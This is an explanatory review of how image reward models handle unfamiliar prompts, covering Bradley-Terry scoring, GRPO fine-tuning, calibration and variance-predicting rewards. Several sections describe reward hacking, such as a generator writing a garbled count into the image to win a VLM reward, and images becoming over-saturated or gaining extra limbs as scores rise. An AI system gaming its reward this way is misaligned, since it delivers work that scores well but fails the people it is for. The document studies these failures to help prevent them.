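# Reward-model uncertainty on unfamiliar prompts in image generation: estimating it, calibrating it and using it in training

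## What does an image reward model learn, and what makes a prompt unfamiliar to it?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers usually train it on a large collection of captioned images, then fine-tune it to produce pictures closer to what people ask for and like. People can't judge every image produced during fine-tuning, so developers use a second network, the reward model, in their place. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a score meant to predict human judgement, and fine-tuning adjusts the generator to raise this score. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what people want, and it depends on the judgements used to train the reward model. When a prompt is unlike any in its training data, the reward model still returns a score, but the score alone doesn't show that it is a guess.

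### From pairs of images to a score

Most of the training data consists of comparisons. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered theirs for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They trained their reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 such examples from 37,523 prompts. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts that users had written, then split the rankings into 136,892 pairs.

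To learn from a pair, the network scores both images, giving $r_1$ and $r_2$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952, converts the difference into a probability:

$$P(\text{image 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. The training loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the image that the annotator chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The loss is about 0.1 when the chosen image leads by 2.2 and about 2.3 when it trails by 2.2. Each training step raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model had given the other image a higher probability. PickScore's training uses a softmax over the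 two scores, which is the same formula when there are two images. If the annotator marks a tie, the target is one half for each image, which pulls the scores together.

The sigmoid is an assumption about how people choose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on language models, derives it by treating the perceived difference in quality as random, with a logistic distribution centered on $r_1 - r_2$. Real annotators' perceptions may not follow that distribution.

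The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores. If two images for one prompt score 3 and 1, scores of 103 and 101 would fit the annotator's choice equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for language models, adding any constant $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that one constraint fixes the zero point for a single pool of items compared with one another. The paper uses the constraint that the scores sum to zero. But images are compared only within a prompt, so each prompt has its own zero point. Because the network shares its weights across prompts, it will settle on some constants, but the annotators' choices don't determine them.

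A score of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore doesn't establish that people would like the first image better. A low score on an unfamiliar prompt also isn't evidence that the reward model is unsure there. The same problem affects ensembles (several reward models scoring the same image), because if the models learn different constants, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Another remedy would be to collect comparisons across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), again on language models, studies this kind of annotation and points out that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to a single prompt.

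### How the score trains a generator

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. The probability of the finished image is intractable to compute, which rules out many standard reinforcement-learning methods. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) instead treats each denoising step as a decision by the generator, which is the "policy" in reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image the generator produces. The only reward is the reward model's score for the finished image. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the generator computes, so the step's probability is easy to calculate exactly.

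Many newer generators use flow matching, which follows a deterministic path from noise to image and so leaves no room for the exploration that reinforcement learning needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added noise to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. This let them apply group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

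GRPO makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, scores them all, and computes for each image an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of denoising steps that produced images with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those that produced images with a negative advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability too far in one round.

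If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these, so the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ drops out and GRPO uses only what the reward model could learn from comparisons. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.399, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.401 give the same four advantages. The update is therefore as large on a prompt where the reward model barely distinguishes the images, and the tiny differences may be pure noise, as on a prompt with a clear winner.

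Finally, the training objective subtracts a KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the generator and a reference model, normally the generator as it was before fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For Flow-GRPO, it reduces to a scaled squared distance between the two models' predicted means at each step.

The penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation, or reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) formally define a proxy as hackable if some generator that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference model. The true reward has no known formula, so experimenters rely on human judges or on measures that training did not optimise. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) relies on human judges, and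 uses the term reward hacking when scores increase while humans judge the images to be worse.

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments show the pattern with the second kind of check. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to verify counts, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty. But on a separate set of prompts, the automatic image-quality score DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, while it stayed at 4.01 with it. When they used PickScore as the reward, leaving out the penalty did not lower the quality scores, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with them, but different random seeds began to produce nearly identical pictures. The GenEval reward is a set of rules, not a learned model, so the GenEval result shows the effect of optimising a partial measure and is less direct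 evidence about errors in learned scores.

A KL penalty limits how strongly an error in the reward acts on the generator, but it does not correct the error. He and colleagues' analysis makes this concrete. Take two images for the same prompt, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and call the probability of the first divided by that of the second their odds. If training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective, the fine-tuned generator's odds are

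$$\text{odds}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

where $\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}$ are the odds under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that wrongly favours the first image by 0.2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the second, as it should be. With $\beta = 0.4$ the factor is 1.6. The stronger penalty also shrinks every correct preference, and Eisenstein and colleagues object on just this ground: training *should* move away from the reference model where the improvement is real.

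### Prompt shift and image shift

Whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a reward model depends on the model's training data. Kirstain and colleagues note that the captions in MS-COCO, a standard dataset, describe photographs of people and objects in everyday settings, whereas users of image generators mostly want fictional scenes that could not be photographed. Prompt shift occurs when the kind of prompt changes between training and use, for example when a reward model trained on comparisons for captions such as "a man riding a bicycle" is used to score images for "a cathedral built from jellyfish".

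Image shift is a change in the pictures. For example, Black and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. A vision-language model described each image in words, and the reward was higher the closer the description came to the prompt. The generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image had a garbled version of "six turtles" written above eight turtles, and the image was still rewarded. The prompts had not changed since the start of training, so a check on the prompts alone would have found nothing unusual.

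Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar images often occur together, since a request for something new tends to produce pictures of something new. But an unfamiliar prompt can also produce a familiar image. For example, "a tabby recumbent upon a chesterfield" is oddly worded but should yield an ordinary picture of a cat on a sofa.

Some image shift can exist before fine-tuning begins. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) observe in *HPSv3* that earlier reward models learned mainly from images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that their ability to generalise to other images had not been validated. When such a model scores images from a generator with a newer architecture, the images differ from those it was trained on, even if the prompts are the same.

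Fine-tuning also moves the generator towards the reward model's errors. Some images for a prompt get a higher score than they deserve. The update cannot distinguish these from images that deserve their high scores, so it makes both more common, and the next round samples from the changed generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) observed this when training the generator Janus-Pro on a fixed training set, using the Human Preference Score (HPS), a widely used reward model. The score rose, but the images became over-saturated and acquired distorted objects and duplicated limbs. On a separate set of 202 pairs, HPS gave the higher score to the image without such defects only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports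 that some reward models encourage garbled text that no prompt requested. To address gradual drift, it compares each new image with one from the frozen original generator for the same prompt.

However, a generator's output can change without becoming unfamiliar to the reward model. When Black and colleagues trained a generator to score highly on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, using prompts that named 45 common animals, its output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The predictor's training data included many artworks, which dominated the highest ratings, so the drawings may have been quite familiar to it. Unfamiliarity depends on distance from the reward model's training data, and distance from the generator's starting point is only a rough guide to that.

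Black and colleagues also found that the effects of fine-tuning carried over to animals, objects and activities outside the training prompts. Presumably this includes effects caused by scoring errors, so a reward model that gives wrong scores on a small family of prompts could also spoil images for prompts not used in fine-tuning.

### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model can be unsure for two reasons. The first is label-noise uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. For example, two annotators compare a soft watercolour with a sharp photograph of the same harbour, and they disagree because their tastes differ, even though the training data contains thousands of examples of each style. If 60% of people prefer the watercolour, the model should predict 60%, and more labels of the same kind won't change that.

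Annotators often disagree about images. Xu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, where coin tosses would agree on half. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 59.9% for an earlier dataset, HPDv2, and 76.5% for their own, HPDv3, but the two sets contain different pairs, so the gap may not come from better annotators. Some of what looks like noise is missing context. In the Pick-a-Pic data, people judged other users' images without knowing what those users had in mind. They predicted the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guesses and 70.5% for PickScore, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same dataset to fit rewards to individual users from their own past choices. To the extent that this works, some disagreement is irreducible only for a model that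 must give everyone the same score.

Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of relevant data. Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign in the Ethiopic script, and no training pair contained that script. People who read it might all agree on which of two images spells the words correctly, but the reward model has had no examples from which to learn the difference. A few thousand suitable comparisons would probably fix that.

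The Bradley-Terry probability has no separate place for the two. An output of 50% may mean that people split evenly, or that the network found nothing to go on. Worse, ignorance does not have to come out as 50%. The network computes a score from whatever features the image has, and if the misspelt sign is brighter and more saturated, it may well get 95%. (Ma and colleagues have their network output a Gaussian distribution for each score; whether its width captures ignorance as well as disagreement is a separate matter.)

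One way to find what a reward model hasn't learned is to train several on the same data and see where they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with language models, training 25 reward models for each task that differed only in their random seeds. On familiar data, these were almost interchangeable. On one summarisation task, the accuracy of the smallest models averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of sixteen outputs, their choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as fine-tuning moved the outputs away from the training data, because the preference labels did not determine how to score such outputs. These results are for text, and the size of the effect may differ for images.

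When training a generator, a reward model's lack of data is more dangerous than disagreement among people. If people split 60 to 40 between two images, favouring the less popular one disappoints only slightly more people than favouring the other. If the reward model lacks data, it can favour an image that almost everyone would reject, and it can repeat that error in the same direction.

### When 90% means 90%

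Comparing a reward model's probabilities with people's choices shows whether the model is calibrated. Across 200 comparisons in which it gives its preferred image a 90% chance, a calibrated model should agree with people about 180 times. If it agrees only 140 times, the observed frequency is 70%, a gap of 20 points. The standard error is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the gap. With ten comparisons, the standard error would be over 14 points, which makes calibration hard to check on unfamiliar prompts, where labels are scarce.

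Expected calibration error averages these gaps. As *RewardUQ* (2026) sets it out for predicted preferences, one sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. In symbols,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\,\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. Add to the 200 comparisons above another 300 at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right. Their gap is zero, and the overall error is 200/500 × 20 = 8 points.

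A reward model can rank images well and still be poorly calibrated. If all the scores of a perfectly calibrated model are multiplied by three, the ranking and accuracy stay the same, but a predicted preference of 60% becomes 77%, and one of 90% becomes 99.9%. Conversely, a model that always predicts 50% cannot rank anything, yet it has a calibration error of zero if the test set contains every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* recommends.

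When the error is a uniform stretch of this kind, it is easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026), a language-model paper, passes the score margin through a sigmoid with two adjustable constants, fits these on half of a labelled test set, and measures an error of 2.76% on the other half. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the correction works on other kinds of prompts.

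Researchers use the word "calibrated" in more than one sense. *InfAlign* (2024) applies it to the relation between a language response's score and its rank among other responses to the same prompt, which varied between prompts in its tests. Others use it for a reward scaled by some confidence measure. "Confidence-adjusted" describes such a reward better unless someone has compared the stated confidence with observed frequencies.

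Even a proper calibration error can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar prompts. A reward model might make 2,000 comparisons at 90% confidence, 1,900 on familiar prompts and 100 on unfamiliar ones. If it is right on 92% of the familiar comparisons (1,748) and 52% of the unfamiliar ones (52), it is right on 1,800 of the 2,000, or exactly 90%. The calibration error for that confidence bin is then zero, although the model is 38 points too confident on the unfamiliar prompts.

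## How much less reliable are image reward models on unfamiliar prompts?

Six studies published between 2023 and 2026 bear on this question, but none measures how a reward model's accuracy changes as prompts get further from its training data, which would quantify the gap directly. They compare types of prompt, translate the prompts, or change the generator, and three of them concern text or video. This indirect evidence suggests that odd wording does little harm by itself, and that accuracy depends a lot on what the reward model has to check in the image.

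### Counting prompts and two-object prompts

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces TIA2, a benchmark that tests how well reward models agree with people about whether an image matches its prompt. It has 550 prompts in three sets. A mixed set of 100 comes from existing collections, including the data behind ImageReward and PickScore. The other two sets are synthetic and use the same 25 everyday objects. One has 150 prompts that ask for one to six of an object ("a realistic photo of six teddy bears"), and the other has 300 that ask for two different objects ("a realistic photo of a deer and a truck"). Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three annotators marked each image good or bad, and the majority decided its label.

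The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one prompt, it is the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kim and colleagues computed it within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores does not affect it.

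| Reward model | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from images and their captions, without human preferences, and they mostly did worse than the other two.

The two-object prompts combine things few users would request together, such as a deer and a truck. ImageReward and PickScore still did slightly better on them than on the mixed set, part of which comes from the same sources as their training data, so synthetic wording alone did not lower their accuracy. The counting prompts use the same template and objects, but ImageReward's AUROC was 0.12 lower on them than on the two-object prompts. PickScore's was 0.05 lower, and only slightly below its AUROC on the mixed set. Counting therefore seems to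 be the weak point, at least for ImageReward.

Some of that difference may come from the images. A failed picture of a deer and a truck can lack the truck, while a failed picture of five deer may show six. AUROC falls when bad images are harder to tell from good ones, even if both types of prompt are equally familiar to the reward model.

Errors among the highest-scoring images matter most in training. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured average precision over the top five images for each prompt, which is high when good images are ranked first. ImageReward reached 0.785 on two-object prompts but 0.611 on counting prompts, in a set where 43% of all images were good. In a separate test, they used each reward model to select one image from 16, 64 or 256 candidates. The selected images' BLIP-2 scores fell as the number of candidates grew.

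TIA2 gives almost no evidence about prompts that ask for written text, such as the shop sign in Ethiopic script, because the generator almost always failed on them. Annotators marked 99.6% of the 500 images for the mixed set's ten text prompts as bad, which leaves two good ones. AUROC needs at least one good and one bad image per prompt, so at least eight of the ten prompts must have dropped out of the average. Newer generators make different mistakes, which is another reason to treat the 2024 figures as historical.

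The three sets also differ in prompt type, which is a poor measure of how far a prompt is from the training prompts. Kim and colleagues did not check how often ImageReward's training prompts included six of the same object.

### Changing the prompt and the response separately

A study of a language reward model comes closer to a controlled test. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023, since revised), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI examined one reward model that scores summaries. The prompt is the text to be summarised and the response is the summary. They machine-translated the English prompts, the English summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

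| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by two points on unfamiliar prompts and by more than six on unfamiliar responses. Calibration error fell slightly with translated prompts but rose clearly with translated summaries. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. That would put its average confidence at about 87% on the English data, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated summaries. The model would therefore have been almost as confident on translated summaries as on the English data, although it was wrong more often.

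Translation is a single, coarse step, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words at increasing rates. Accuracy fell as corruption increased, and garbling the summaries again lowered it more than garbling the prompts. Garbled prompts had little effect on calibration. With lightly garbled summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavily garbled ones, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean text. The translated data behaved roughly like text with 15% of its words disturbed, which is in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues warn that such corruption doesn't represent a real shift, and that a human preference between two summaries may no longer hold once both are nonsense.

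If image reward models follow the same pattern, a picture slightly outside the training data would be more dangerous than a bizarre one, because the model's confidence would not yet have dropped. Results from one language model on one task are not enough to assume that they do. That model's pretraining also covered many languages, which LeVine and colleagues suspect made the translations more familiar to it.

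Even when the prompts consisted of random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. They conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This deserves some suspicion, because a reward model that largely ignored the prompt would behave the same way. It would pick the better-written summary whatever the source text, and so would appear robust to any prompt. The equivalent for images is a reward model that picks the prettier picture without checking it against the request.

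### What preference training can erase

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the same image against two captions, one correct and one incorrect, so a reward model can't pass by favoring prettier images. The model passes if it gives the correct caption the higher score, and random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

The widely used reward models did well when the incorrect caption mentioned something that was not in the image. ImageReward was right 96.1% of the time and PickScore 81.6%. On WhatsUp, which tests positions such as "A is above B", ImageReward scored 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2, a version of the Human Preference Score, 50.0%. On CountBench, which tests counts up to ten, PickScore scored 73.8% and ImageReward 63.4%. PickScore also scored higher than ImageReward on TIA2's counting prompts.

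HPSv3 did much better on positions, at 85.9%. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), which scored 97.0% on positions before any preference training. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to HPSv3, the average score on eight tests of visual understanding fell from 89.4% to 76.5%, while agreement with human choices on ImageReward's test set rose from 56.6% to 66.8%.

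To check whether preference training was responsible, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's comparisons alone. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual understanding score fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Accuracy dropped from 91.2% to 73.2% on WhatsUp, but only from 60.4% to 59.0% on one counting test. Training fewer of the weights preserved slightly more visual understanding but reduced the gain in preference accuracy. Averaging the new weights with the old ones did not help.

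They attribute this to the training pairs, in which two images made for one prompt usually differ in sharpness, colour and style as well as in whether they match the prompt. If the sharper image tends to be preferred, the network can lower its loss by detecting sharpness, and training does little to teach it which object is above another. A prompt that specifies position is then effectively unfamiliar, even if every word in it is common, because position decided few of the training pairs.

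However, a test that compares two captions compares scores across prompts, so each prompt's arbitrary constant affects the result. Suppose a reward model ranks images correctly for "three dogs" and for "four dogs", but adds a large constant to every score for "three dogs". It would fail this test on every picture of four dogs, yet it could still guide GRPO well. Some of the low scores, and some of the seven-point loss, may therefore come from differences in these constants rather than from poorer image recognition.

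The remedy that Su and colleagues propose, CrossPairs, uses the same kind of comparison for training. They took existing datasets of questions about images and turned them into pairs with one image, a correct caption and an incorrect one, for instance by exchanging left and right or changing a count by one. To see why this helps, split the score for prompt $x$ and image $y$ into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(y) + m(x,y)$$

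Here $a(y)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which reflects its general appeal, and $m(x,y)$ is whatever depends on the prompt. For an ordinary pair, the loss depends on

$$[a(y_1) - a(y_2)] + [m(x,y_1) - m(x,y_2)]$$

so a difference in appeal can do all the work. For a CrossPair it depends on $m(x_1,y) - m(x_2,y)$. The image's appeal cancels, and the network can reduce the loss only by judging the match or by exploiting some regularity in the captions. The comparison also ties together the constants of the two prompts, which ordinary pairs never do.

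Su and colleagues mixed 37,444 CrossPairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs. Preference accuracy stayed at 66.3% and visual understanding recovered to an average of 85.3%, though results varied by test. Accuracy on the counting test rose to 71.7%, from 60.4% before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on a test of spatial relations fell to 74.5%, below both the original network (87.3%) and the version trained without CrossPairs (78.9%). The training pairs covered counting, position and the binding of colours and other attributes to objects. There is no particular reason to expect better judgement on prompts that require something else, such as reading an unfamiliar script.

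In a further experiment, which avoids the problem of constants, Su and colleagues used SD-Turbo to generate 50 images for each GenEval prompt and had each reward model select one. The image their model selected was correct for 64.5% of prompts, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model. The gain is small, and the competing reward models differ in size and training data, so this is only modest evidence that CrossPairs improved what the network can detect.

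Su and colleagues also tried scoring images by asking the vision-language model "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. They then fine-tuned the model on human comparisons, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two images' scores. Its visual understanding stayed well above that of the version with an ordinary scoring layer, but its preference accuracy was about two points lower. The formula may partly explain the lower accuracy. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, which the formula converts to a predicted preference of only 73%, so the model could never express a strong preference.

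They call this calibrating the model's uncertainty, but they compare the two versions by accuracy, which can't show whether the "Yes" probabilities match observed frequencies.

### Defects that all the rewards missed

Scores can also be unreliable on familiar prompts. Besides HPS, Hong and colleagues tried three other rewards on Janus-Pro with the same fixed training set. These were Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

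HPS led to over-saturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head, appeared under all four rewards. Combining two rewards made the other quality measures more stable during training but did not remove these defects.

Hong and colleagues tested eight existing rewards, including HPS, on their 202 pairs of clean and defective images, counting a tie as half right. ImageReward was the most accurate, at 68%, followed by UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that gives ratings, at 65%. An aesthetic predictor scored 42% and the image-quality measure MANIQA 39%. The standard error was about 3.5 points, so those two probably did worse than chance, tending to favour the defective image.

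DeQA, the quality measure whose fall revealed the damage in Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO runs, scored 51%. It may well detect a general loss of quality, but a steady DeQA score doesn't rule out extra limbs.

Grounding DINO and ORM failed less severely. They gave the two images equal scores on 143 and 149 pairs respectively, presumably because the requested objects were present in both. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% and 74% of the time. In GRPO, a tie is less harmful than a wrong preference because it favours neither image, but it also does nothing to discourage the defect.

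A vision-language model scored 80% on the same test after its instruction was tuned on about 200 labelled images. Comparing it with reward models that never had such labels isn't fair, but the result does show that the defects can be detected from the images. If every available reward model misses a defect, however, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

### Benchmark accuracy and the choice of generator

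A reward model can be less dependable in training than its published accuracy suggests. The clearest evidence comes from video. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, predicted which of two generated videos people preferred without looking at either. For each pair, they chose the video whose generator had won more often against the other generator elsewhere in the dataset. This matched 77.4% of the labels in VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% in GenAI-Bench and 78.2% in VBench-2.0. VideoReward, a reward model trained on human comparisons, matched 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6%.

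A reward model can therefore do well on such benchmarks by recognising the visual style of a strong generator's images. That ability is useless in GRPO, where every image in a group comes from the same generator. TIA2 doesn't have this problem because all its images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Li and colleagues also constructed pairs of videos that differed in a known way, and ran PickScore, an image reward model, on their frames. PickScore chose the intended video 89.6% of the time when the other came from a weaker generator given the same prompt. It did so 78.0% of the time when the same generator made both videos but the prompt for one had an altered or missing attribute, and 68.0% of the time when the only difference was that one video used 8 denoising steps instead of 50. People chose the intended video in 98%, 98% and 84% of the pairs they judged, respectively, so the last comparison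 is harder for people too. Still, PickScore was most accurate at comparing videos from different generators, which fine-tuning a single generator never requires.

A reward model that relies on a generator's look could also make errors when new generators appear. People preferred Sora's videos in 61.9% of comparisons, but VideoReward, which had no Sora videos in its training data, scored them higher in only 47.9%. It also underrated the other generator missing from its training data and overrated the two that were included. Li and colleagues note that, with only four generators, such a split would occur by chance one time in eight.

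In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a video reward model on held-out videos from the same source as its training data, then on videos that newer generators had made from a separate set of prompts. The model's accuracy in judging whether a video matched its prompt fell from 79.0% to 60.3%. Its accuracy in judging physical plausibility and deformed bodies rose slightly, from 78.5% to 80.1%.

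Of the seven existing reward models tested alongside it, four did better on the second set at judging how well videos matched the prompt, and none lost more than nine points, so the second set was not simply harder. On plausibility, four of the seven also improved, some by a wide margin, so those videos may have been easier to judge, which could hide a loss.

The prompts and the generators changed together, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point fall comes from the prompts, but the fall was in the judgement that depends on reading them. It also erased the model's lead over its competitors. VideoPhy, another video reward model, scored 24 points lower on the familiar videos but the same, 60.5%, on the new ones.

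## Can a reward model learn to state its own uncertainty?

An ordinary reward model returns one number for each image. Some newer ones return a mean and a variance, and treat the score as a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with those parameters. Developers intend a large variance to mark an unreliable score. But the training data has no labels for the variance, so the network has to learn it from the same comparisons it uses to learn the mean, and these cover only the training prompts.

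### From two distributions to one probability

Suppose the scores of two images are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their difference is then also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and variance $v_1 + v_2$. People prefer the first image when the difference is above zero, so

$$P(\text{image 1 preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

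where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Statisticians call this the probit form, and it goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.25, the denominator is about 0.71 and the probability is 92%. If each variance is 2, the denominator is 2 and the probability drops to 69%, although the means haven't moved.

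HPSv3 uses a different formula, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, developed for language models. Their model, PURM, keeps the Bradley-Terry sigmoid and averages it over all the score differences that the two Gaussians allow:

$$P(\text{image 1 preferred}) = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ v_1+v_2)\,dz$$

This integral has no simple solution, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing random values of $z$ and averaging their sigmoids. The two formulas give quite different probabilities for the same mean gap of 1:

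| Sum of the two variances | Probit | Averaged sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 71% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% |

The sigmoid already contains noise equivalent to a variance of about 3.3, and the predicted variances add to it. A predicted variance of zero therefore means certainty in the probit form, but in HPSv3 it means the prediction is as noisy as an ordinary Bradley-Terry one. For the same reason, HPSv3's variance has little effect on the loss when score gaps are small, so these comparisons provide little signal for learning it.

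### Why the variance rises on wrongly ranked pairs

Let $m$ be the mean score of the image the annotator chose minus that of the other, and let $S$ be the sum of the two variances. The probit loss for the pair is $-\log \Phi(m/\sqrt{S})$. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, work out how it changes with $S$ for their image reward model, SURE-LRM:

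$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial S} = \frac{\varphi(q)}{\Phi(q)}\cdot\frac{m}{2S^{3/2}}, \qquad q = \frac{m}{\sqrt{S}}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. Every factor except $m$ is positive, so the sign of $m$ determines whether training raises or lowers the variance. Training lowers the variance if the model ranks the pair correctly, which moves the prediction further from 50%, and raises it if the model ranks the pair wrongly, which moves the prediction towards 50%. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the variance, so training on the pair doesn't change the variance.

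Sun and colleagues explain that the averaged sigmoid behaves in the same way because of its shape. The curve bends downwards above zero, so spreading out the score difference there lowers the average probability, while below zero it bends upwards and spreading raises the average.

In both cases, an error has the same effect on the variance whether the annotator clicked on the wrong image, people's tastes are split, or the network can't count to six. The variance can therefore reflect more than annotator disagreement. A network that regularly misranks counting prompts during training could learn to give them a high variance even if every annotator agreed. But a large network can fit most consistent labels in its training set, so its remaining errors will tend to be on inconsistent ones.

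Raising the variance also lets a network reduce its loss without getting better at ranking. For a pair with $m = -1$, variances of 0.25 each give the annotator's choice an 8% chance and a loss of 2.54. Variances of 2 each raise the chance to 31% and reduce the loss to 1.18, but the ranking is still wrong. High variance also slows the correction of the means, because the gradient on $m$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$ for a given $q$. When the means are nearly equal, a hundredfold increase in $S$ makes that gradient ten times smaller.

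Li and colleagues counter this with a regulariser, an extra loss term that charges for variance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\log v_1 + \log v_2)$$

averaged over training pairs. Raising both variances from 0.25 to 2 increases this term by $\log 8$, or 2.08, and saves 1.37 in the example above. The inflation still pays if the regulariser's weight is below about 0.66, so the size of the learned variances depends partly on a number that the developers choose.

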